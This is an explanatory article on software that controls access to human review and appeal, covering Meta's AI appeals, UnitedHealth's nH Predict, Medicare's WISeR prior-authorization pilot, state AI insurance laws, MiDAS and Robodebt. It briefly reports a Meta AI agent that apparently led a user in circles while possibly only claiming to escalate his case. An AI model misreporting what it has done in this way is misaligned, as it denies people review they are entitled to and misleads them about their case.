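# AI systems as gatekeepers to human review and the right to appeal

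## What it means for software to control access to human review

Insurers, benefit agencies, online platforms and employers turn down large numbers of people, and many use software to select which of those cases staff will review. A gate, or gatekeeper model, is software whose output wholly or largely determines whether a case reaches a human with the power to change the outcome. Some gates are AI models that read an appeal and close it. Others are simpler, such as a scoring formula or a help-page chatbot.

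In September 2026, after Meta shut down her Facebook and Instagram accounts, Jasmine Ault of Toronto could reach only AI chatbots, which did not resolve the problem, The Canadian Press reported in *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026). Within minutes of her pressing the appeal button, Meta told her that it had closed the case and that she could not appeal again, according to CBC News reporting cited in SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026). Meta has not said publicly which rule she broke, so the ban may have been correct. But she had no way to find out whether a person with the authority to check it had ever done so.

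### The chain from first decision to court

Staff, software or both make the first decision in a case. A decision against the person is a refusal, whether it denies an insurance claim, stops a benefit, removes a post, bans an account or rejects a job application. The person, or someone acting for them, can then appeal by asking for the decision to be reviewed. The appeal next reaches the gate, which determines whether it goes to a human reviewer. The last stage is a court or other body outside the institution.

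Human review here means that a person examines the individual case, can see the evidence and has authority to change the decision. A call-centre worker who can only read out the status of a ticket does not provide human review.

Government agencies have been building such chains the longest. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) takes Australian administrative law as its model. An agency notifies the person of its decision and explains how to seek a review. On request, it supplies a statement of reasons, with its findings of fact and the evidence behind them. The agency usually reviews the decision itself first. An external tribunal may then make a fresh decision on the facts, while a court can only consider whether the agency acted lawfully and, if it did not, order it to decide again. Each step depends on the one before, since people need notice to know there is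 a decision to appeal and reasons to know what to argue against. Where an outside body takes only cases that have finished internal review, software that leaves an internal appeal pending also prevents the person from reaching that body.

Private companies can also create the final stage of review. Meta set up the Oversight Board to rule on some of its content decisions. In one case, which Meta itself referred, the Oversight Board (2026) examined the permanent disabling of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers.

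### Who decides, and who controls the way to a person

Whether AI made a decision and whether AI controls access to a human being are separate questions, though arguments about automated decisions often merge them. A caseworker may refuse a benefit claim by hand, after which the claimant spends a week arguing with an automated phone line. AI did not make that decision, but it controls whether anyone hears her. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, describes the reverse case at Norway's immigration directorate, which automated only the approvals of family-immigration and citizenship applications and left all other applicants to a caseworker. The software there makes decisions with legal effect but does not stop anyone from reaching a person. At Meta, AI often does both. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported that AI deletes accounts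 by mistake and that the only way to appeal is often through more AI.

An institution can truthfully say that its software doesn't decide cases without addressing how the software affects human review. From 2015 to 2020, the British Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. When two campaigning organisations challenged it, the Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". That may have been true, but the allocation determined how much scrutiny officers gave each application. The Home Office stopped using the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

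European data protection law defines an automated decision mainly by its final step. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) point out that an early automated stage can foreclose outcomes even though a human acts later, and that an organisation with adequate human input overall may still fully automate decisions for some people. Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing their article for Jotwell, notes that as a result some people never get the protection of human input. For example, an employer can truthfully say that people make its hiring decisions even if software rejected most applicants before anyone read their applications.

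### Five forms of gate

Referral takes place before the institution has refused anything. In prior authorization, for example, an insurer must approve a treatment in advance if it is to pay for it, and its program might approve a routine scan but pass an unusual request to a doctor. Sending a case to a human reviewer is called escalation, and the effect of a referral system depends mostly on which cases the software escalates. In the strictest design, the software escalates every case it would otherwise refuse. Under the rules of ETIAS, the European Union's travel authorisation system for visa-exempt visitors, the software issues an authorisation if its checks find nothing, and national officials handle every application that produces a hit. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid, adopts the same principle. The system may queue people for human review but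 may not reject anyone by itself.

Looser designs also let the software refuse, so they depend on it to recognise the cases it handles badly. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, lists the belief that software will do this among the common mistaken assumptions about automation. It warns that a system may register high uncertainty and carry on regardless unless its designers built in an explicit way to hand the case over. Its example of a case that should go to a person is a benefit claim in which income records conflict with what the claimant declared. Even an explicit handover rule works only as well as the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the rule escalates any claim on which confidence falls below 90%, a model that reports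 95% on claims it gets right only 70% of the time will send none of them to a person.

Later in the process, software can screen or close an appeal that a person has already made, as seems to have happened in Toronto. Ault's case was not the only one. The technology columnist Ed Baig told an AARP reader that other people had apparently lost their appeals to Meta too, with denials arriving in minutes. Such a fast denial doesn't prove that no human looked, but it makes a careful reading hard to believe. Lyons and colleagues ask whether an algorithmic review would simply produce the same decision again. If the same model reads the same evidence, it mostly will. A second review needs a different model or facts that the first one lacked. The Oversight Board decision includes a call for companies to prioritise human review in edge cases and to let users give written reasons for their appeals, which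 would at least supply the facts.

Chatbots and phone agents can stand between people and the staff who could review their cases. Daniel Fisk Bennett, a video creator in Washington State, had trouble getting paid by Facebook and needed to change his page name to his legal name. By his account, reported by KIRO 7, the company's AI agent led him in circles for days, until he asked whether it was actually escalating the matter or only saying so. A customer in that position cannot check the answer. The same technology could also make review easier to get. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that an agency's AI could explain a refusal to the claimant, identify further evidence that would strengthen the case, and set out the steps of an appeal. At present, this guidance goes mostly to people who can pay for a lawyer. The article says the explanations must be accurate and give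 the agency's actual reasons, not a story composed afterwards to discourage appeals. It adds, fairly, that explanations written by officials carry the same risk.

Ranking leaves low-placed cases unread. Suppose a recruiter receives 1,000 applications, software ranks them, and she fills the post after reading the first 50. The other 950 go unread, though nobody rejected them on their merits. *AllotNet* has a strict rule about rejection, but it does not prevent this, because people at the bottom of a queue are protected only if staff get that far. Its design does let the human in charge set the ranking weights and ask why a case is placed where it is. This makes a bad ordering easier to notice, but it does not give staff more time to read cases.

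Software that schedules human reviews controls when a person reads an appeal. Suppose an insurer refuses to cover a patient's rehabilitation stay, and she has to leave the facility on Friday. The insurer's program might put her appeal in a three-week queue. The human reviewer will have full authority to reverse the refusal, but by the time they read the appeal, she will have gone home or paid the bill herself.

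### Gates that refuse nothing

Ranking and scheduling can keep a person from reaching human review without a new refusal. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) distinguishes formal access to an institution, meaning the right to submit something and have it dated, from timely access to a decision. Talon Doak, a DJ in Calgary, had only formal access. Instagram disabled his business account, and he told CTV News that he appealed right away, that Meta said the process takes one to two days, and that about 130 days later he had heard nothing. CTV did not establish whether software ordered the queue or Meta was short of staff, but the effect on Doak's business was the same either way.

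An institution can also offer no route to human review, or one so obscure that few people take it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) collects evidence of this from public and private bodies. American states using algorithms had failed to tell people about decisions, or had told them too little about how to appeal. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed against a moderation decision and 245 had chosen not to. Some of the 245 did not know how to appeal, and others expected no reply. People may not even know that software was involved. The Legal Action Group, writing about a British tool that helps select marriages for investigation, notes that those affected often see only the end of the process, such as a letter announcing the investigation.

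Silent exclusion of this kind is hard to count. A refusal is wrongful if a careful reviewer with all the evidence would reverse it under the applicable rules, and a gate miss is a wrongful refusal that the gate fails to send to a person. The overturn rate is the share of reviewed refusals that reviewers reverse. It excludes gate misses, since no reviewer sees them, so it can differ greatly from the share of all refusals that are wrongful.

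### Why institutions use gates

High volume puts pressure on human review. In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of pieces of content every day, according to a statement by its chief global affairs officer quoted in SmarterArticles. Reviewing just one million removals at five minutes each would take about 83,000 working hours, or more than 10,000 eight-hour shifts, and there would be another million to review the next day. Benefit agencies and employers don't face that volume, but they also have fewer staff.

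High volume makes cost and speed reasons to use software. Consistency is a separate reason, and for some kinds of case a better one, because a fixed rule treats identical claims alike and two tired officials may not. Software may also be more accurate than the people it replaces. Meta says that in its own tests its newer AI makes 13% fewer moderation mistakes than humans. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) reports that unnamed employees told the Guardian the AI struggles with nuance, and that one said its mistakes can happen at greater scale because it works faster. Meta and the employees could both be right, since a lower error rate across far more decisions can still mean more people wrongly refused.

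Institutions rationed human attention before they used software to do it. Courts limit the length of appeal briefs, and a person with a record of vexatious lawsuits may need a judge's permission to file another without a lawyer, as *Flow-by-Flow* points out. An agency that removed its gate would probably review cases in order of arrival, which makes urgent cases wait behind trivial ones. A gate that put the most likely mistakes first would make better use of scarce reviewers. The case against gates in general is therefore weak, and the argument has to be about which cases a particular gate holds back and whether anyone would notice a mistake.

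### What review is for

The obvious purpose of human review is to correct errors, which is also the easiest purpose to measure. A second reader may catch a misfiled document or a misread photograph, but only if they actually judge the case. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, can lead reviewers to sign off without doing so.

Job seekers seem to value appeals for more than correcting errors, though. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices each between pairs of hypothetical hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, whether a rejected applicant could get a human review, and whether 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants were wrongly rejected, among other features. Offering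 the appeal raised the probability that a respondent chose a system by about 16 percentage points. That effect hardly changed as the error rate rose, although it should have grown if respondents valued appeals only for correcting errors. Involving a human in the decision raised the probability by about 27 points, nearly as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%.

The experiment measured stated preferences about systems described on a screen. Respondents learned that re-review was available but not how often it succeeded, and none of the systems was near-perfect. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that better accuracy will make appeals unnecessary. People also seem to give an institution a good deal of credit for involving a human somewhere in the process. Two arrangements counted as human involvement. In one, AI only made suggestions to a human. In the other, AI screened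 the applicants first, and a human decided among those who passed. Respondents liked the second almost as much as the first, although applicants whom the software screens out never reach the human.

Respondents may have valued being heard as well as accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which having a voice made a procedure seem fairer even when it came too late to change the decision. An institution could therefore make its procedure seem fairer by offering a hearing that changes nothing. Contestability, the degree to which a person can challenge a decision and have the challenge change it, is a more demanding standard. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics principles and found no consensus about what contestability is, but broad agreement that it exists to protect individuals.

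Review also holds someone answerable, because an appeal obliges an institution to give a reason for its decision and produce a person who will stand behind it. Houston's school district used a statistical model to rate its teachers and ended some of their contracts based on its ratings. The company behind the model treated its code and method as trade secrets, so nobody could tell the teachers how it had calculated their scores. Lyons and colleagues recount that twelve teachers and their union successfully argued in court that they had no meaningful way to challenge such a dismissal. Appeals work one case at a time, however, so a reviewer who corrects one teacher's score may never learn that the same fault lowered a hundred others. Lyons and colleagues suggest auditing the whole system for such faults.

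## How health insurers route claims to clinicians

American health insurers commonly follow the strictest referral rule, under which software may approve a request for treatment but only a clinician may refuse one. Cohere Health, a company that reviews treatment requests, told HMP Global Learning Network that its software can approve a clearly qualifying request in 10 or 15 seconds. The company said that requests needing clinical judgment go to its nurses and doctors, and only they can refuse or change a request.

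The rule makes sense because a wrongful refusal can do more harm than a wrongful approval. If software wrongly approves a back injection, the insurer pays a bill it didn't owe, but a wrongful refusal can leave the patient in pain or paying for the injection herself. The rule also gives insurers some reason to approve doubtful cases, since an automatic approval saves a clinician's time. But clinicians may still see a case late or with half the records missing, and an insurer that never answers a request hasn't broken the rule, because it applies only to refusals.

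### nH Predict and the nursing-home stay

Medicare is the federal health insurance for Americans who are 65 or older or have disabilities. The government pays for care directly in traditional Medicare, while private insurers provide the benefits under contract in Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth Group sells Medicare Advantage plans, and its subsidiary naviHealth reviews the care that members receive after they leave hospital. Some naviHealth staff use a prediction tool called nH Predict. UnitedHealth Group described how they use it in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which it filed in February in a lawsuit over the tool.

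Suppose a member leaves the hospital after a hip fracture and enters a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. A naviHealth care coordinator, usually a clinician such as a nurse or physical therapist, follows the case. nH Predict uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long the member will stay, how much therapy she will need, how far she will recover and where she will go next. The coordinator uses these estimates to prepare for her discharge, for example by arranging home care, and to help choose the date of the next review. On that date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either authorizes more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a licensed physician.

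Coordinators may approve care, but only a medical director may deny it, after deciding whether the member still meets Medicare's conditions. One condition is that the member needs daily skilled care that, as a practical matter, she can get only as an inpatient in a skilled nursing facility. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators, some 1,500 of whom work on continuing stays, and about 122 medical directors. Whether that is enough medical directors depends on how many cases the coordinators send them.

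UnitedHealth says its medical directors assess each member individually and do not rely on nH Predict. It also says coordinators stopped using the tool for any part of prior authorization in May 2023. On this account, the software never denies coverage, and a coordinator, not the software, selects the cases that go to a doctor.

The tool can still affect the outcome by influencing the review date. If its estimate leads one coordinator to review a patient on day 14 and another to review a similar patient on day 21, the first patient faces a possible refusal a week earlier, even if the doctors apply identical criteria to both. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgment and that Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway. That is a reasonable answer if coordinators often depart from the tool's estimate, but if they nearly always follow it, the software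 in practice determines when a patient's coverage comes into question.

### What the Lokken case has and has not established

Patients and families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023, in a federal case named after the estate of Gene B. Lokken. They allege that the companies used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse coverage, although clinical staff and physicians were supposed to make those decisions under the plan documents. They want to represent everyone in UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans who lost benefits through the tool since November 2019. UnitedHealth denies that the tool made any of the decisions to refuse coverage.

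The plaintiffs can point to an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations on how Medicare Advantage insurers refuse care after a hospital stay. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), the investigation confirmed that UnitedHealth's denial rate for claims for this care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

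This fits the plaintiffs' allegation but is far from proving it. UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and review procedures along with the tool, so refusals could have risen even if nH Predict decided no cases. It is also unclear from the higher rate how many of the extra refusals were wrongful, since UnitedHealth may previously have approved stays that didn't meet Medicare's conditions. Finding out would require rereading the individual files.

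The magistrate judge who issued the March 2026 order used the Senate report only to decide which documents the plaintiffs could see. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on what its developers designed nH Predict to do, including whether they meant it to replace doctors' decisions. It must also produce records on the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, how it evaluated and paid the coordinators and medical directors, and how its internal AI Review Board assessed the tool. Some of these records go back to 2017, so the plaintiffs can compare the company's practice before and after it adopted the tool.

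UnitedHealth does not have to disclose nH Predict's source code, or the data, rules and medical guidelines behind its predictions, because the judge reasoned that these have no bearing on a contract claim. The plaintiffs may learn how staff used nH Predict without learning whether its predictions were any good. The judge left for later the question of whether the company used it to make coverage decisions, calling this "a merits-based argument."

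The case against UnitedHealth was still undecided in August 2026, when the two sides were arguing about a new defence. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs say that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the claims review they were promised. UnitedHealth wanted to invoke the filed-rate doctrine in response, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that it had raised this defence more than a year after the deadline. The two sides had not yet exchanged expert reports, and the court had not decided whether the case could proceed as a class action.

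### How a request moves through WISeR

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorization, which means that doctors must get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, started a six-year pilot of the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in traditional Medicare's history. It covers 13 kinds of service that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. A private technology company handles the reviews in each state, and CMS encourages these companies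 to use AI.

A doctor who wants to give one of these treatments can request approval from the vendor, directly or through the contractor that processes Medicare claims in her region. The vendor is supposed to answer within three days, or within two if waiting could seriously endanger the patient. If the vendor approves the request, the claims contractor will generally pay. The doctor can instead treat the patient first and submit a claim, which the vendor reviews before Medicare pays.

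If the software can't approve a request, a person must review it. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that a clinician with relevant expertise must review every "non-affirmation", the agency's term for an advance refusal. The doctor can resubmit the request any number of times, and can ask each time to discuss it with a clinician at the vendor.

However, a resubmission is not an appeal. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), an appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the service and Medicare has denied the claim. The doctor must warn the patient beforehand that Medicare may not pay. Someone therefore has to risk an unpaid bill before anyone outside the vendor will reconsider the case. A patient who can't afford that risk, or whose doctor won't treat her on those terms, can only send the request back to the vendor that refused it. The bill can also cover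 more than the treatment, because Medicare will deny payment for certain associated services too.

According to a report by Senator Maria Cantwell's office, the vendor refused a request for a spinal injection for Mr Edgerly, a patient in Washington State, on March 4, 2026. His back pain kept him from driving or leaving the house. He offered to pay for the injection himself while his provider contested the refusal, but the provider turned him down. The approval came on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first request. Cantwell opposes WISeR and presumably chose a striking case, but the sequence of events follows from the program's design. Edgerly could not file a formal appeal because he had not yet been treated.

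### What the vendors earn

WISeR vendors receive a share of the spending that their refusals avert. Medicare's ordinary claims contractors also review some claims before payment, but CMS pays them for the cost of the work, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the vendor's payment for an advance refusal starts from a regional benchmark, the average amount Medicare spends on that service. CMS then applies a discount, the vendor's payment rate and an adjustment for quality. Howie (2026) reported in *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* that the American Heart Association put the vendors' share at 10–20% of the savings. If a treatment had a benchmark of $1,000 and the payment rate were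 15%, a refusal that stands would earn the vendor $150 before the discount and quality adjustment, and an approval would earn it nothing.

CMS argues that the design still discourages wrongful refusals. The vendor gets at most one payment per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and it pays for every review. It earns nothing if it later approves the request, and it loses the payment if the patient or doctor wins an appeal. CMS also audits decisions and cuts the pay of vendors that are slow or inaccurate. It can remove a vendor from the program.

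Some of these penalties are weaker than they sound. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records about WISeR and published about 1,000 pages of them in September 2026. The records show that a low quality score reduces a vendor's payments by only 5–10%. In the example above, a 10% cut would leave the vendor with $135. A vendor can lose its whole payment only if a doctor provides the treatment without approval and someone then appeals. If the doctor gives up instead, the vendor keeps its payment whether or not the refusal was right.

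The cost of repeated reviews is probably a better deterrent. A doctor who resubmits a sound request three times makes the vendor pay for three more reviews, and the vendor loses its fee if it finally approves the request. This protects patients whose doctors have the staff to persist. Expulsion would hurt a vendor most, though CMS would have to find a replacement to cover a whole state.

### The first months of WISeR

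Two vendors alone refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to records EFF obtained. One of them, Virtix Health, which covers Washington State, refused more requests than it approved. Neither figure shows how many refusals were wrong, and a program aimed at overused treatments should refuse a fair number of requests.

In Texas, by contrast, Cohere approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review, according to Washington Post Intelligence figures cited in PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. About 22 of every 38 requests not approved at first were therefore approved later. This is decent evidence that Cohere's doctors do more than confirm what the software has flagged, but it also means that many patients who qualified had to wait for a doctor to approve their requests. Some of the later approvals may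 have come from better paperwork rather than a doctor's second opinion, since Cohere's chief medical officer, Brian Covino, expects approval rates to rise as physicians learn which documents to send. For comparison, Medicare Advantage insurers approved more than 92% of requests at least in part in 2024.

Virtix and Cohere must both have a clinician review every refusal, but this requirement evidently permits very different refusal rates. The companies cover different states and may receive a different mix of requests, which could explain part of the gap. Some Washington doctors doubt that Virtix's reviews are genuine. Jeb Shepard of the state medical association told Howie that these doctors believe a trained physician would never have made some of the refusals. They are inferring this from the outcomes, and nobody has published records of how long Virtix's clinicians spend on a file or what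 they look at. A clinician could also read every file and still lean towards the software's recommendation.

Delays have kept patients from treatment at least as much as refusals have. The EFF records show that one request went unanswered for 83 days. At University of Washington Medicine, authorizations that used to take one to three days were taking 15 to 20, and 16 hospitals in the state reported waits two to four times longer than before. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS told New Jersey's vendor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. CMS told Arizona's vendor, Zyter, that it had learned of no decision letters going out. Virtix had sent some blank or incomplete letters. The companies that replied mostly blamed the rushed start, and Zyter said that its problems were technical and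 had not affected clinical review.

Requiring approval can burden patients even when the request is eventually approved. Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, has for years driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City each quarter for a spinal injection. Tahir (2026) reported in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that Curry arrived in February to learn that he now needed approval, went home and came back about a month later. The two round trips took ten hours for one injection. His case would presumably be counted as an approval in WISeR's statistics.

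About a month before the launch, Ohio's vendor, Innovaccer, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested, and said it would automatically approve every request until the system was ready. This is the obvious fallback under a rule that lets software approve requests but not refuse them, and it errs in the patient's favour, but it only helps if requests get through. Innovaccer's portal was supposed to open on January 5 and was still not working on February 5. In March, Ohio medical providers complained of waiting weeks for an answer, and one wrote of cases waiting more than a month and a half for the tracking number that WISeR issues with a decision. No clinician had to review these cases because nobody had refused them.

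Counts of refusals and delays also leave out patients whose doctors never requested approval. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) summarises a study by researchers at Brown and the University of Minnesota, who used electronic health records to compare treatment in the six pilot states with trends elsewhere. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services studied. The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed. Some of the gap must reflect refusals and late answers, but doctors may also have stopped proposing treatments they expected the vendor to question. The researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. If much of it was necessary, an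 audit of refused requests would miss the harm to patients whose doctors never submitted a request.

### CMS's defence and the fight in Congress

CMS has a serious case for the WISeR pilot. Some providers have billed Medicare heavily for skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators that did not help their patients, and an unnecessary procedure can cause pain, bleeding or infection. The pilot applies Medicare's existing coverage criteria to a short list of services, and it excludes emergency care and anything that would be dangerous to delay. A doctor who obtains approval also knows before the procedure that Medicare will generally pay. CMS planned to start exempting doctors with a strong record in July 2026, reportedly those who win approval at least 90% of the time, which would leave reviewers more time for the rest.

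The letters to vendors also reflect partly well on the agency, since CMS spotted the backlogs within weeks and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay. Not every medical group objects to how the program works. In the Texas Medical Association's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise*, the association's president called updates to the process an encouraging sign for doctors who had hesitated to use Cohere's portal.

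The dispute in Congress has been partly about who authorised the pilot. In May 2026, GAO concluded that CMS's notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO reasoned that the new procedure affected the rights of patients and doctors because it could change the outcome of claims, even though the coverage criteria stayed the same.

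GAO's opinion did not stop the pilot, but it helped make a resolution to repeal it possible. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking one up. The vote followed party lines, according to *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026). Opposition in the House has been less partisan. The Republican-led Appropriations Committee voted unanimously in June to bar spending on WISeR or any similar program in traditional Medicare. But Congress then passed a stopgap spending law without the ban, and the House did not try to add it, according to HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff.

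WISeR was therefore still running at the start of December 2026. The stopgap expires on December 11, and the ban remains in the House's draft health spending bill for 2027. Lawmakers could include the ban in whatever they pass next, though they dropped a similar one from the 2026 spending law. Democrats, who have led the effort to repeal WISeR, take control of both chambers on January 3.

### Insurance rules and the plans they do not reach

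Federal rules for Medicare Advantage limit how plans can use tools like nH Predict. Since January 2024, regulations have required a plan to judge medical necessity from the individual member's circumstances, including her medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review a refusal on medical grounds before the plan issues it. In February 2024, CMS clarified in guidance that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need nursing-home care, but may not end her coverage on the prediction alone. The plan must first reassess her and establish that she no longer qualifies.

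UnitedHealth's process would comply with that guidance if it works as the company describes. But the guidance contains little about choosing review dates. A plan could let software decide when to reassess each patient and still reassess each one properly.

California was early to write the approve-only rule into a law about AI. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids software to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's own history and the provider's recommendation. Insurers also may not let a tool base its determination solely on data about groups of patients. Because the law covers delay, it applies to software that leaves a request sitting in a queue, which a ban on automated refusals would miss.

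Other states followed in 2025 with different wording. Maryland's HB 820 also forbids software to deny, delay or modify care. Nebraska's LB 77 only prevents an algorithm from being the sole basis for doing so, which an insurer could arguably satisfy by having a doctor endorse the software's recommendation. Texas's SB 815 is stricter, since it bars an automated system from making an adverse decision even in part. Arizona's HB 2175, which applies from mid-2026, requires the insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually and exercise independent judgment. This seems the most useful of these rules for a patient who suspects a doctor rubber-stamped a refusal, because it concerns what the doctor did rather than how much the software contributed. Proving a breach would still require access to the insurer's records.

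Many insured Americans get no protection from these state laws. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans. It exempts state insurance regulation, but does not let a state treat an employer's plan as an insurer. If an employer buys insurance, the state's AI law applies to the insurer. If the employer pays claims from its own funds, as is the case for most workers with employer coverage, the state law generally does not apply, even when the employer hires the same insurer to review the claims. California's SB 1120 may therefore protect only some of the Californians who carry the same company's insurance card.

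ERISA requires a plan to consult a health professional only when someone appeals against a refusal that involved medical judgment. The professional must be suitably trained, and the person deciding the appeal can't be the one who made the first decision or that person's subordinate. A patient who sues can generally recover the benefit itself but not compensation for what happened to her without it. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004) that she can't get around this by suing under state law.

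Medicare preempts state law even more broadly. Federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans displace nearly all state regulation except licensing and solvency rules, so SB 1120 does not protect members of those plans either. Preemption also limits what members can sue over. In February 2025, the judge in *Lokken* dismissed every claim except those for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith. The dismissed claims would have required the court to decide whether patients were entitled to more care or whether clinical judgments were reasonable, which the Medicare Act reserves for its own process. The other claims survived because the court could resolve them by comparing UnitedHealth's conduct with the promises in its coverage documents. If other courts agree, a member's best chance of suing over an automated refusal will depend on the wording of her plan's coverage documents.

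Texas and Arizona are in Medicare's WISeR pilot and have laws against automated refusals, but those laws regulate private insurers, not traditional Medicare. Patients in the pilot rely instead on CMS's terms for the program, which guarantee that a clinician will review a refusal.

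## How benefit agencies put software before the caseworker

American health insurers commonly let software approve requests but leave refusals to clinicians. Some benefit agencies, by contrast, have let software make findings against people with no caseworker involved. Others use it to answer the phone, sort the post or draft rulings after appeal hearings.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan began using a $47 million computer system called MiDAS to process unemployment claims and detect fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) explained that MiDAS sent claimants a questionnaire if the data on their claims conflicted. Claimants who sued in federal court alleged that many questionnaires went to online accounts they no longer checked, and that MiDAS treated a missing reply as fraud. Accused claimants had to repay the benefits with a penalty unless they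 appealed and won.

MiDAS also often accused people of fraud without all the information it needed to judge whether they had committed it. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press, described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, suggest that the cause was a fault in importing data.

The 93% in that headline comes from the state's first review, which covered only some of the cases. A later review gives a better measure because it covered 62,784 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, the computer had decided 40,195 of these by itself, and reviewers reversed 85% of those decisions. Overall, reviewers reversed about 44,000 (70%) of the 62,784 penalties, and the state set out to refund $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases,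 To Refund $21M* (2017).

The remaining 22,589 cases began with the computer and then went to an investigator. Roughly 10,000 of them, or about 44%, were reversed, based on subtracting the computer-only reversals from the total. Investigators may have received a different mix of cases, but their findings were still wrong far too often for an accusation of fraud.

Claimants resolved only 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total, through appeals. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. The auditor also found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). That should have prompted the agency to recheck the other 93% of cases much sooner.

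In autumn 2015 the agency said that employees would start double-checking MiDAS's findings, FOX 17 (2016) reported. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could sue the state for damages over violations of their constitutional right to due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic no more advanced than division. From July 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the figures didn't match, it often spread the annual total evenly over the year, a method known as income averaging.

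Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six months, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her annual income would assign her A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year. She would then appear to have concealed A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and to owe money back. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady incomes, and many people claim benefits because their income is unsteady.

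Recipients had to disprove the debt. The scheme covered overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so they might have needed payslips that were several years old. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who could not respond to the letters because of disability or distress. The department's files had markers that should have exempted vulnerable people or got them more help, but staff applied these inconsistently and the markers often lapsed.

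The appeal system failed differently in Australia than in Michigan. Some recipients reached the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an outside body that could decide their cases anew, and it rejected income averaging in many decisions. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and the department kept averaging other recipients' income until November 2019.

By then the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It had collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported. A court ruled against the scheme in 2019, and a class action ended in a A$1.2 billion settlement the following year. The government also reduced to zero every debt based on averaging.

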